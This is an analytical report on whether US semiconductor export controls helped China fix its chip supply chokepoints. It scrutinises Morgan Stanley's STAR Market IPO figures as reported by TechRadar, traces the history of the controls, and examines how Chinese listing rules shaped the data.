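# The 2026 report that US export controls helped China tackle its chip supply chokepoints

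## The controls, the chokepoints and the September 2026 claim

US export controls on semiconductors ban sales to China of advanced chips and the machines and software for making them, or require a government licence for those sales. On 3 September 2026 the technology news site TechRadar reported, in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, that these rules had helped Chinese companies fix weak points in their supply chain. TechRadar relied on an article in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. That article used data from the investment bank Morgan Stanley on companies going public on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's technology board.

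TechRadar made three claims. It said that more of the companies going public now work on products China has had to import, that these gaps are closing to the point where China might not need US hardware even if the restrictions ended overnight, and that the restrictions caused this by giving Chinese companies an incentive to develop alternatives. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a company can go public years before it sells a working machine, and that machine may owe more to Chinese state funding than to US controls. Controls can also have opposing effects. They push Chinese buyers, investors and officials towards domestic suppliers (the incentive effect), but they also lower Chinese industry's output and quality and slow its progress by withholding foreign inputs (the deprivation effect).

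### Making an advanced chip

An advanced chip is a piece of silicon carrying billions of tiny switches, called transistors, wired together in layers. The industry labels its manufacturing processes by "node", a figure in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) that once matched the size of features on the chip but is now mainly a generation name. A smaller number means a newer process. Few companies both design and make advanced chips. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI processors, owns no chip factories, or "fabs", and pays a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Its usual foundry is TSMC of Taiwan. China's largest foundry is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC).

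Engineers first lay out a chip's circuits in electronic design automation (EDA) software and check that they will work before manufacturing. Three suppliers took about 70% of the industry's global revenue in 2018, according to the PRC Ministry of Education's *35 Key "Stranglehold" Technologies* (2020), a digest of Chinese newspaper articles. They were Cadence and Synopsys of the United States, and Mentor, an American company now owned by Germany's Siemens. Chinese EDA programs existed but did not support the most advanced processes. The finished layout goes onto photomasks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip.

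A chip starts as a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon. Shin-Etsu and SUMCO of Japan are the largest producers, followed by GlobalWafers of Taiwan, Siltronic of Germany and SK Siltron of South Korea. Fabs also use large amounts of gases and chemicals. The hardest of these to replace is photoresist, a coating that changes where light strikes it, so that a chemical wash can remove some areas and leave others. Japanese companies, including JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu, dominate the advanced grades. Even South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers depend on them, according to Defense One (2024), while Chinese firms sell less advanced resists for the cheap chips in cars and consumer goods.

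A lithography machine projects a photomask's pattern onto a coated wafer, and the shorter the wavelength of its light, the finer the lines it can print. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, made by ASML of the Netherlands and by Nikon and Canon of Japan, use wavelengths as short as 193 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light, and ASML is their only commercial supplier. A fab without EUV can still print small features by multi-patterning, which splits one layer's pattern over several DUV exposures. Each extra exposure adds time, cost and another chance of misalignment, which lowers the yield, the share of chips that work. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the Chinese contender, remains well behind ASML and Nikon. Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), therefore call lithography "the critical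 chokepoint" in CSET's *China lags in chip lithography, influential DC think tank says*.

After exposure, etching tools cut the pattern into the material beneath the resist, and deposition tools add films of metal or insulator, some only a few atoms thick. A wafer goes through coating, exposure, etching and deposition dozens of times. Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan are the main foreign suppliers. Between steps, inspection machines search the wafer for defects and measure whether the layers line up. KLA of California leads that market. A fab that is short of inspection tools can still print chips, but its engineers take longer to find out why some of them fail.

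An AI processor also needs nearby memory that can supply data fast enough to keep it busy. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this with stacks of DRAM chips, the ordinary working memory of computers, wired together vertically. The main makers are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. Some experts regard HBM as a key chokepoint for the Ascend AI processors of the Chinese technology company Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

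Packaging, the final step, mounts the processor and memory on a common base and connects them. TSMC does much of this work for AI chips, and ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States are large packaging specialists. Packaging also matters for China because a company can combine several chips made with an older process into one more powerful unit, which partly overcomes the limit set by lithography.

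### What makes an input a chokepoint

A chokepoint is an input that a country's industry needs, cannot yet make well enough itself, and can get from only a few foreign suppliers. Market share alone is a poor guide to which inputs are chokepoints. Japan holds 88% of the market for wafer handlers, but the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* explains that these are fairly simple machines that several other countries, including China, already make. Austria's EV Group has a similar share, 83%, of the market for tools that align and bond wafers, and one German firm has most of the rest. How much such concentration hurts an importing country depends on how hard the tool is to copy and how long a fab can run without new ones.

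The Chinese term for a chokepoint is *kabozi* (卡脖子), "stuck at the neck", also translated as "stranglehold". It became more common in 2018. That April, the US Commerce Department barred American companies from selling to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and ZTE had to halt most of its operations until Washington lifted the ban in July. Science and Technology Daily, a newspaper under China's science ministry, then published a series of articles on 35 technologies that China had to import, including one on chips with a headline about ZTE. China's main science funding body also launched an emergency project on the chokepoint problem, according to the newsletter The Asymmetric.

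The newspaper reported that the best Chinese lithography machine worked at 90 nm, roughly the level of a personal computer processor from 2004, while foreign machines had reached a dozen or so nanometres. The most advanced chips in mass production were at 28 nm in China and 10 nm abroad. The list also included design software and photoresists, though the photoresist article dealt mainly with display panels. Much of the list was unrelated to semiconductors, including heavy-duty gas turbines, steel for aircraft landing gear, milling cutters for railway track and electron microscopes. A company can therefore work on a chokepoint without working on chips, although most of the chokepoint companies in Morgan Stanley's 2026 data belong to the chip supply chain.

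The articles also discussed why the dependence persisted. CSET's researchers, who analysed the series, found that Chinese companies, including state-owned ones, often bought foreign components because they doubted the quality of domestic ones. Breakthroughs at Chinese universities frequently failed to find commercial use. A new supplier needs demanding customers in order to improve, but can't win them until its product is good. A foreign ban could help such suppliers by taking away the buyers' preferred option. This is the most plausible mechanism behind the incentive effect, and it would work best where a Chinese product already existed but was unpopular. It would do much less for EUV lithography, where there was no Chinese product to buy.

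However, Chinese officials had identified the problem, and Chinese firms had begun to work on it, years before the broad US rules of October 2022. In a 2016 national innovation strategy, officials complained that others controlled the country's "key and core technologies", and the 2018 articles described progress in replacing imports through domestic research, reverse engineering and buying companies. The 2022 rules therefore cannot explain why the effort began. But the ZTE ban was also a US export restriction, so US pressure in a wider sense may well have strengthened the effort.

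### The controls since 2019

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Exporters need a licence to send China any chip or machine above a certain technical level, or to send controlled items to foreign organisations on the Entity List. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Because nearly every advanced fab uses American tools, the US government can use this rule to block sales to China of chips made in Taiwan.

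A licence requirement is not always a ban. BIS may review applications case by case or under a "presumption of denial", which some lawyers regard as a ban in practice. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC, both on the Entity List, between November 2020 and April 2021.

BIS added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019. That year the Dutch government, under American pressure, declined to renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to SMIC, and ASML never shipped the machine. This was legally a Dutch decision, and it remains one of the most consequential restrictions China faces. In May 2020 BIS widened the foreign direct product rule to cover any company using US technology to make chips for Huawei, which cut Huawei off from TSMC. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List that December.

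Before October 2022, US controls had mostly targeted named companies. That month, the US government imposed licence requirements on China as a whole, covering advanced logic chips, chips used in supercomputing, and the equipment to make them. The rules covered Nvidia's A100 and H100 processors. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China, cutting the speed of the link between processors from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, just enough to fall below the threshold. In October 2023 BIS changed the test to include a chip's total processing performance and its performance per unit of area. The new test covered the A800 and H800 too, and Nvidia designed the slower H20. The US government also negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to bring their controls on chipmaking machines closer to its own.

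BIS made its largest extension of the controls in December 2024. It placed country-wide controls on HBM and advanced packaging equipment, added controls aimed at DUV multi-patterning, widened the foreign direct product rule to cover chipmaking equipment, and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List.

The coverage was still uneven. Materials and older-generation technology stayed largely open, and BIS had confirmed in 2023 that its controls did not cover photomasks. Changxin Memory Technologies, the company leading China's work on HBM, was not on the Entity List as of September 2025 and could buy American equipment. AMEC, one of China's top toolmakers, had a standing exemption from some licence requirements until December 2024. BIS also took months to draft its rules, which gave Chinese buyers time to stockpile. These gaps help test the causal claim. If the controls drove Chinese firms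 to find substitutes, the pressure to do so should have been strongest for the inputs and companies the controls covered. Similar progress in photomasks or wafers would suggest other causes, or at least a general fear of what Washington might restrict next.

From 2025 the second Trump administration tightened some export controls, loosened others and began trading them for concessions. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that the Biden administration had issued in its last days. It began requiring licences to export the H20 in April 2025, then in August approved sales of that chip and of the MI308, from Nvidia's American rival AMD, on condition that the US government receive 15% of the proceeds. It restricted EDA software in May and dropped the restriction in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of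 rare earth magnets to American firms.

The larger loosening concerned Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to China in return for a 25% payment. On 15 January 2026 BIS moved the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided that a laboratory in the United States had tested them first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). In late February a Commerce Department official told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Sales followed, and in the quarter to 25 October 2026 Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper family, which includes the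 H200. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the shipments had stopped. She gave no reason and did not indicate whether they would resume, according to a Reuters story reprinted as Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing had raised its own objections to Nvidia's China chips since 2025.

Another measure, the Affiliates Rule of 30 September 2025, would extend Entity List restrictions to any company in which listed organisations hold 50% or more. Without it, a listed company can buy through a subsidiary. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule within two months because of trade negotiations with China, the law firm Miller & Chevalier reported in *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension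 of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027.

The most recent major rule restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. A company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them in a data centre in, for example, Malaysia. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed on 16 November, requires exporters to obtain a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Online retailers and social media companies may still rent computing power for their recommendation systems. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia,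 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now also need a licence because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. American companies operating in those countries are exempt if they meet reporting conditions. The rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule. The new rule took effect on 19 November, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

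China's commerce ministry objected on 17 November that the rule disrupted global supply chains. On 29 November Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, told CNN that Washington would tighten the controls further if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

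### What US officials wanted from the controls

Whether the controls have backfired depends on what they were meant to do, and officials have described their purpose in more than one way. The 2018 act lets the president restrict exports that could make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set a broader goal in a speech in September 2022, weeks before the October rules. He argued that the United States had earlier been content to stay a couple of generations ahead but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips, though he gave no date or number for that goal.

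The Congressional Research Service, drawing on Sullivan's speech and the texts of the rules, describes two further aims: to keep commercial chip technology from strengthening China's armed forces, and to counter and slow China's effort to build a self-sufficient semiconductor industry. If the controls helped Chinese companies fix their chokepoints, they worked directly against this last aim. They could still have served the others, since a country may gain many toolmakers and remain short of the processors that train leading AI models.

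The November 2026 rule is mainly about computing power. BIS wrote that the restrictions would undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced AI models on American chips, and named weapons development and cyber-espionage among the dangers. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as protection for "America's lead in the AI race". That goal implies judging the controls by how much advanced computing China can make, buy or rent compared with the United States. The number of Chinese firms working on chokepoints is at most an early sign of this.

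Those who favour loosening the controls argue that if Chinese companies can buy good American chips, they will keep relying on them, and Chinese chipmakers will struggle to find customers. Opponents reply that Beijing already pursues self-reliance and shuts foreign firms out of its market as Chinese ones catch up. In their view, American sales would supply the chips China lacks in the meantime without removing its motive to make its own.

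## What Morgan Stanley counted on Shanghai's STAR Market

TechRadar took the figures in its story from the South China Morning Post's account of Morgan Stanley's data. The story does not give the title of the bank's research, name the companies or explain how its analysts classified them.

According to TechRadar, the data cover 229 initial public offerings (IPOs), companies' first sales of shares on a stock exchange, between 2022 and 2026. About one in five of the 2026 IPOs came from companies working on a chokepoint, up from fewer than one in ten in 2022. The bank identified 21 such companies "in 2026", 19 of them closely tied to the semiconductor supply chain. It estimated that about 60% of the companies listing in 2026 contribute to China's drive for self-sufficiency, up from 41% in 2022.

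TechRadar attributes the count of 21 and the self-sufficiency estimates to Morgan Stanley, and it cites the South China Morning Post for the claim that the number of companies addressing foreign dependence has more than doubled in four years. Its headline credits a "report" with finding that US export controls helped China, but the article cites no source for its claims that the restrictions gave China an incentive to develop alternatives and that China may no longer need US hardware. Morgan Stanley may have counted the companies without taking a view on why their share had risen.

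### The two categories

The chokepoint category includes only companies trying to fill specific gaps left by foreign suppliers, while the self-sufficiency category includes any company that makes Chinese supply chains less dependent on imports. A company developing an advanced photoresist, a product that Japanese firms dominate, would presumably belong in the chokepoint category. A company selling a simpler resist that other Chinese firms already make would count only toward self-sufficiency.

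The self-sufficiency share of listings rose by 19 percentage points, from 41% to 60%, while the chokepoint share rose by about 11, from perhaps 9% to 20%. If every chokepoint company also counts towards self-sufficiency, as seems likely, chokepoint companies account for more than half of the overall increase, and the remaining self-sufficiency companies went from about 32% of listings to 40%.

How the analysts assigned companies matters a great deal because many are hard to classify. *China's semiconductor companies speed up IPOs in 2026* (Global Times, 2026) describes recent STAR applicants, including Enflame, which designs AI chips. Enflame's processors could replace Nvidia's, but it needs a foundry to make them, and Chinese foundries still depend on foreign lithography machines. Another applicant, XPHOR of Shanghai, makes silicon photonic chips, which carry data as light, and wants to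 raise 2.43 billion yuan (about $358 million). An analyst could call XPHOR a chokepoint company or not, depending on whether the test is what Washington restricts, what China imports or where Chinese products are worse.

Changxin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which leads China's work on high-bandwidth memory, is a clearer example. It published the prospectus for its STAR listing in July 2026 and planned to raise 29.5 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *CXMT releases IPO prospectus as China accelerates tech sector listings* (2026). These three companies illustrate the type, but it is unknown whether Morgan Stanley counted any of them.

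More than 80% of companies on the STAR Market have core products aimed at replacing imports or securing Chinese control of a technology, according to 黄 (2026), in *科创板开市七年*, an article for the board's seventh anniversary from the Chinese business news service Yicai. That is far above Morgan Stanley's 41% for 2022, and timing can't explain the difference. Around 550 of the board's 610 companies had listed by mid-2023, going by the yearly figures in 黄 and 杜 (2026), in *《智向未来 第一财经•科创板七周年全景报告》发布（附链接）*, Yicai's summary of its review of the board. The 80% therefore mostly describes companies that listed around 2022 or earlier. Yicai and Morgan Stanley must have used different definitions, or the earliest companies must have been much more focused on replacing imports than those of 2022.

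The exchange itself uses a third classification. One of its deputy general managers said "emerging and future industries" made up nearly 90% of the past year's new applicants, according to 证券时报's *上交所副总经理苑多然：新兴产业和未来产业占科创板近一年IPO新增申报企业近9成*. This share isn't comparable with either of the others, because an industry can be new without China having depended on foreigners for it. But any of the three could easily be quoted as the proportion of STAR companies serving China's technology drive.

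Morgan Stanley also classifies companies to inform investors rather than to measure dependence. In a brochure on its Asian research, the bank describes its publications as offering "actionable investment ideas". An investor who expects Beijing to favour domestic suppliers wants a list of companies that would benefit, and a fairly loose list may be enough. Someone measuring a chokepoint needs to know what each company sells, which import it would replace, and whether Chinese factories have accepted it. The bank also has a commercial interest in Chinese listings. In an interview with Chuang, in *Hong Kong a ‘critical bridge’ as global investors ‘rediscover’ China*, its head of investment banking for Asia-Pacific promoted Hong Kong as a way for innovative Chinese companies to reach global investors. The analysts' categories therefore need a published definition before anyone uses them to judge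 US policy, though none of this is evidence that the analysts shaded their numbers.

The exchange restricts the board to a list of strategic industries, so applicants benefit from presenting their businesses as contributing to national goals such as import substitution. If the analysts relied on prospectuses, a change in how companies describe themselves could raise both shares even if their products stayed the same.

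### How many companies listed in 2026

If 21 companies were one in five of the 2026 IPOs, there were about 105 IPOs that year (21 ÷ 0.20), which would leave about 124 of the 229 for 2022 to 2025 combined.

The STAR Market cannot have added 105 companies in 2026 by 3 September, when TechRadar published its story. The board had 589 companies at the end of August 2025, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2025). The 611th, a drug developer, joined on 21 July 2026, according to 东方财富网's *七载深耕 破土成林 科创板筑起硬科技产业矩阵* (2026). The board had grown by 22 companies in almost eleven months, and some of those joined before the end of 2025. To reach 105, more than 80 companies would have had to list in the remaining six weeks or so, roughly four times as many as had joined in the previous eleven months.

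The implied figure for the earlier years is too low. 黄 and 杜 report that more than 100 companies listed in each of the board's first four years, which ended in July 2023, and about 20 in each of the next three. That makes about 160 listings in the four years to mid-2026, excluding any from the first half of 2022. KPMG's *Chinese Mainland and Hong Kong IPO Markets* (2025) also shows few STAR listings in the middle of the period, with seven in the first half of 2024 and seven in the first half of 2025.

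Morgan Stanley's sample of 229, however, probably does cover every STAR listing since the start of 2022. The board's third year had more than 100 listings, and half of that year fell in 2022. If the listings were evenly spread, at least 50 came in that half. Adding these to the 160 gives about 210 or more by mid-2026. The mistake is therefore probably in the account of the 21 companies. If the bank found 21 chokepoint companies among all 229, they make up 9% of the total, and "in 2026" might refer to when the bank did its analysis.

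Another possibility is that the bank included companies that had applied to list but had not yet done so. The exchange accepted 48 applications in 2025 and 49 in the first half of 2026, a total of 97, which is close to 105. If the sample also left out 2023, 2024 and 2025, the other 124 companies would be a believable number for 2022. But TechRadar describes an analysis of IPOs between 2022 and 2026, so the bank would have had to leave out three of those years and also count applicants, which may withdraw or fail the exchange's review, as IPOs. Spreading the 21 over all five years requires only one misplaced date, so it is the better explanation, though only the bank's own list could confirm it.

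### A larger share of fewer listings

The distinction matters because the number of companies listing each year fell sharply. The table shows how the figures might fit together if 21 is the total for the whole period. The assumptions are 110 listings in 2022, 20 in 2026 and a chokepoint share of 9% in 2022. They are consistent with the published figures but are not Morgan Stanley's own.

| | 2022 | 2023–2025 | 2026 | Whole period |
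|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR listings | 110 | 99 | 20 | 229 |
| Chokepoint companies | 10 | 7 | 4 | 21 |
| Chokepoint share | 9% | 7% | 20% | 9% |

In this example, the chokepoint share more than doubles, but the number of chokepoint companies going public falls from ten to four. To double that number, all 20 companies listing in 2026 would have to be working on chokepoints. The claim that the number of such companies has "more than doubled" is therefore almost certainly a misreading of the percentages. It would be true only if Morgan Stanley had included applicants.

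TechRadar's statement that the number of semiconductor IPOs has risen is doubtful for the same reason. The lawyers Shen and Xue write in *Impact of foreign semiconductor export restrictions on domestic listing* that semiconductor companies made up nearly 20% of the board by mid-2023. If semiconductor companies had a similar share of the 2022 listings, more than 20 went public that year, which is about as many companies of all kinds as the board has listed in each of the last three years. Their figure also shows that the bank's chokepoint category must be much narrower than "semiconductors", since fewer than one in ten of the 2022 listings qualified for it.

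The 2026 share is based on so few listings that reclassifying one or two companies changes it substantially. If there really had been 105 listings, 21 of them by chokepoint companies, it would take five reclassifications to lower the share from 20% to about 15%. With 20 listings, reclassifying one company has the same effect, and reclassifying two lowers the share to 10%, almost exactly where it was in 2022. An analyst's decision about whether Enflame's processors or XPHOR's photonic chips address a chokepoint could therefore produce much of the trend.

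Luck could also account for some of it. Suppose that every company going public had a 1 in 11 chance of working on a chokepoint, which is the 2022 rate in the table, and that this never changed. The chance of finding at least four such companies in a group of 20 would be

1 − [P(0) + P(1) + P(2) + P(3)] ≈ 0.10,

where P(k) is the binomial probability of exactly k. An increase of this size would therefore turn up about one time in ten with no change at all in the underlying mix. Had there been 21 out of 105, luck would be a very poor explanation, with a probability well under 1%. Readers who take the 21 as a count for 2026 alone will therefore think the evidence much stronger than it probably is.

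Counting companies also ignores their size. CXMT would have the same weight in Morgan Stanley's percentages as a small valve maker, though its offering alone was to bring in about $4.3 billion. All the technology companies that listed in mainland China in 2026 had raised $3.1 billion by late June, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI, chip firms are driving an onshore IPO rebound* (2026). An industry's share of the money raised can also differ greatly from its share of companies. Shen and Xue report that semiconductor companies, about a fifth of the board, took nearly half of the proceeds in the first half of 2023.

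The sample also leaves out much of the industry. SMIC and the toolmaker AMEC had both listed on the STAR Market before 2022, and Huawei has never sold shares to the public. Morgan Stanley's figures will not change if one of these companies replaces an important American tool or chip, or if a chokepoint company lists in Hong Kong or Shenzhen instead.

Among the few companies now reaching the STAR Market, a larger share than before appears to be working on things China has had to import. This shows where Chinese investors can put their money and which businesses regulators are willing to approve. It is weak evidence about how many companies in China as a whole are working on chokepoints, a number that has probably risen a lot without these figures capturing it.

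### From a listing to a working substitute

A count of IPOs cannot support TechRadar's suggestion that China might no longer need US hardware, even if every company counted is working on a real chokepoint. A company that wants to replace an imported photoresist has to make one that works, produce it consistently, and persuade a fab to risk its wafers on it. The chokepoint remains until Chinese suppliers can meet enough of the industry's demand at an acceptable quality and price. A company can go public at any stage of this process, and several competitors may list before any of them has enough customers.

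Companies often go public before they have built the production lines that investors are funding. XPHOR, for example, intends to use its IPO proceeds to expand capacity. CXMT already makes and sells memory on a large scale, but foreign companies still dominate HBM. An increase in listings may mean that more production is coming, or that the supply gap is still wide enough to attract investors.

People close to the STAR Market describe mixed progress. Yang Cong, finance chief of the STAR-listed equipment maker Tianzhun, told 黄 that Chinese suppliers had completely replaced imports in some areas of components such as laser sensors and optical lenses, and had improved a great deal in others. A representative of the investment bank CICC was more cautious about inputs further up the supply chain, saying that Chinese companies were still in the second or even third tier in some materials and key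 components, though catching up quickly. The chokepoint label would fit these products best. Evidence from factories and purchasing records is a much better guide to them than data from the stock exchange.

The same article allows a rough comparison of aims and results. More than 80% of STAR companies, or about 490, have core products intended to replace imports or secure domestic control. About 380 companies have at least one product or technology at an "internationally advanced" level. At least 100 of the companies aiming to replace imports therefore have no product or technology at that level. The number may be higher, because some of the 380 may not be among the 490. A company can also count as advanced for one product while its main product lags behind.

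### Listings and the timing of the controls

A company that lists in 2026 began its work well before then. CXMT was founded in 2016, three years before Washington put Huawei on the Entity List and six before the broad controls of October 2022, so its founding cannot have been a response to either. Xu Jianyi, chairman of Jianxin, a maker of superconducting equipment, told Huang that the company's research goals had not changed since its IPO, but that the money had allowed it to work faster, hire better people and build more capacity. An IPO date is therefore a poor guide to when a company took up a problem, although it may mark when the company could spend more on it.

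The same delay affects the 2022 baseline. Soon after the October rules, Pan and Cao reported in the South China Morning Post that nine companies in the semiconductor supply chain were seeking to raise about $3 billion through IPOs. Six designed chips, and the others included a packaging firm and a foundry. Companies need months to prepare an application, so most of these plans were probably under way before the rules appeared. Most of the companies that listed in 2022 did so before October or had nearly finished listing by then. The comparison between 2022 and 2026 is therefore between companies that prepared to list before the broad controls and companies that prepared afterwards. US pressure had already begun by 2022, though, since the ZTE ban was then four years old.

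The STAR Market was partly a product of that earlier period. President Xi Jinping proposed it in 2018, and market watchers saw it as a way to use share sales to support innovation and domestic substitution, according to Zhang (2026) in the South China Morning Post. It opened with 25 companies in July 2019, more than three years before the October 2022 rules. The ZTE ban may have helped prompt Beijing to create this channel for financing import substitution, but the controls on whole classes of chips and machines came too late to have done so.

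The controls could still have helped existing companies by pushing fabs to try Chinese tools, since the extra sales make a Chinese toolmaker easier to take public. Cheng Zhong, finance chief of the test equipment maker HYC, told Huang that many customers now look for domestic machines to replace imported ones because they worry about supply security. This is consistent with the incentive effect, but it does not show how large the effect was or how much of the worry came from rules that Washington had actually imposed.

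The concentration in semiconductors is the strongest evidence in Morgan Stanley's data for the causal claim. Nineteen of the 21 chokepoint companies belong to the chip supply chain, where US controls have been heaviest. If the controls had done nothing, one might expect more companies working on the turbines, bearings and microscopes that were also on the 2018 Chinese list of 35 technologies. However, the pattern may be partly circular. If the analysts treated an input as a chokepoint because Washington had restricted it, chokepoint companies would cluster in restricted industries by definition. Demand is another explanation. Global Times attributes the 2026 rush of chip IPOs to surging demand for AI computing power, which would have made chip companies attractive to investors with or without export controls.

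A more informative count would separate companies working on restricted inputs, such as advanced etching tools, from those working on unrestricted ones, such as photomasks, and compare how fast each group's listings grew after October 2022. But 21 companies over five years would be too few for a reliable answer, even if all their names were known. The comparison would also have to account for a delay in IPO approvals, which Chinese regulators held back for about 18 months, according to Zhang in *China may ease IPO curbs as CSRC head signals policy loosening*. If they then approved technology companies ahead of others, the chokepoint share would have risen even without new US rules.

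## Listing rules and state money as another explanation

Chinese regulators decide which companies may go public and when, so they could have raised the chokepoint share of new listings by admitting chokepoint companies ahead of others. State investors could also have raised it by funding these companies' growth until they were ready to list.

### How a company gets onto the STAR Market

The STAR Market opened with a registration-based listing system, which China extended to all its mainland exchanges in early 2023 (Huang 2026, *Star Market-Listed Firms Have Raised USD177 Billion in Seven Years*). Under such a system, officials are supposed to check only that an applicant has disclosed enough for investors to judge it for themselves. An investment bank prepares the application. The Shanghai Stock Exchange sends rounds of written questions, and its listing committee votes on it. The China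 Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the national regulator, must then register the offering before the company can sell shares.

An applicant also has to meet one of several listing standards. Four of the original five combine an expected market value with minimum sales or profits. The fifth has no minimum for sales or profits, but it requires an expected value of at least 4 billion yuan (about $590 million) and a technology or main product that officials consider promising enough. Its main early users were drug developers. A loss-making chip company that already has customers can often use one of the other standards.

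Listing committees turn down very few applicants. In the first nine months of 2026 the committees of the three mainland exchanges approved companies at 134 of 140 hearings, according to 北京商报's *超七成拿到注册批文！A股前三季度IPO上会企业达137家，已超去年全年* (2026). Most companies that fail withdraw earlier, under questioning from the exchange, and a few are held up after the hearing. Bohua, an applicant to Shenzhen's ChiNext board, passed its committee in January 2023 and then waited more than three years for registration before it withdrew, the financial daily 证券时报 reported in October 2026. The memory maker CXMT passed its committee on 27 May 2026, applied for registration the same day and was trading two months later. Officials can therefore favour a company or an industry without formally rejecting others.

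Permission to list is scarce and valuable. 魏 (2026), in *硬科技主导A股前三季度IPO，120只新股募资2109亿*, found that all 120 companies that listed on mainland exchanges in 2026 up to 24 September ended their first day above the offer price. The average gain was 270%, and on the STAR Market it was about 420%. Investors would have paid more for these shares, and would probably have bought shares in other companies too. The number of listings therefore reflects which companies officials admitted more than which companies investors wanted to fund.

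After October 2022, the exchange's reviewers also began asking chip companies to explain how each article of the new US export controls affected them, according to Shen and Xue. Reviewers treated the controls as a threat to a company's survival, which could have made it harder for chip companies to list. But applicants commonly answered that they were replacing foreign suppliers with Chinese ones. A company preparing to list thus had a reason to make such a plan, or at least to write one down.

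### The rules and the listings since 2022

The number of companies joining the STAR Market fell by almost 90% between 2022 and 2024 and has recovered only slightly. The figures below for 2022 to 2025 come from KPMG, and those for 2026 from 北京商报's *数量、募资额双增 前三季度123只新股上市* (2026).

| Period | STAR listings | Money raised (billion yuan) | Average per company (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 123 | 252.7 | 2.1 |
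| 2023 | 67 | 143.9 | 2.1 |
| 2024 | 15 | 15.2 | 1.0 |
| 2025 | 18 | 34.6 | 1.9 |
| January–September 2026 | 19 | 105.5 | 5.6 |

KPMG reports that six companies listed in the first quarter of 2026. Adding them to the totals for 2022 to 2025 gives 229, the same number of listings as in Morgan Stanley's data. If the bank's data stop in March, its percentages for 2026 are based on only about six companies, and one chokepoint company would account for about a sixth of the listings. The September total also rules out 21 chokepoint listings in 2026 alone.

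The tightening began in the summer of 2023, when Chinese share prices were weak. In August the CSRC announced that it would temporarily slow the pace of IPOs, which compete with existing shares for investors' money. A Deloitte review carried by FutureCFO attributed the year's decline in IPOs to this policy. IPO proceeds on the mainland exchanges fell from 146 billion yuan in the second quarter to 36 billion in the fourth. Companies without profits fared worst. After the drug developer Zhixiang Jintai listed under the fifth standard on 20 June 2023, no other company did so for two years, according to Caixin Global (2025).

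In April 2024 the CSRC raised the STAR Market's technological requirements as well. It lifted one threshold for three-year research spending from 60 million to 80 million yuan, and the usual minimum number of patents from five to seven. Only 15 companies listed that year, and they raised 94% less than those that listed in 2022.

Most of the companies waiting to list gave up or were turned away. According to KPMG's quarterly counts, the STAR Market had 115 active applicants at the end of 2023 and 26 in March 2025. Only about 20 companies listed in those 15 months, so roughly 70 others must have left the queue without listing, or more if new applicants joined. Morgan Stanley's percentages leave out companies that withdrew, however important their products.

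The CSRC reopened the board to loss-making technology companies in mid-2025 by reviving the fifth standard and creating a "growth tier" for them. Eight companies had listed in the first nine months of the year, raising 8.1 billion yuan, according to KPMG (2025). KPMG's full-year total, which included listings expected in December, implies another ten in the last quarter, raising 26.5 billion. Nearly half of the year's money went to three chip companies: Moore Threads and MetaX, which design AI processors, and Xi'an Eswin Material, which makes silicon wafers. The upturn followed the rule change by a few months and the broad US controls by three years. Eswin's listing is also hard to attribute to US restrictions on its own product, since materials such as wafers remained largely unrestricted.

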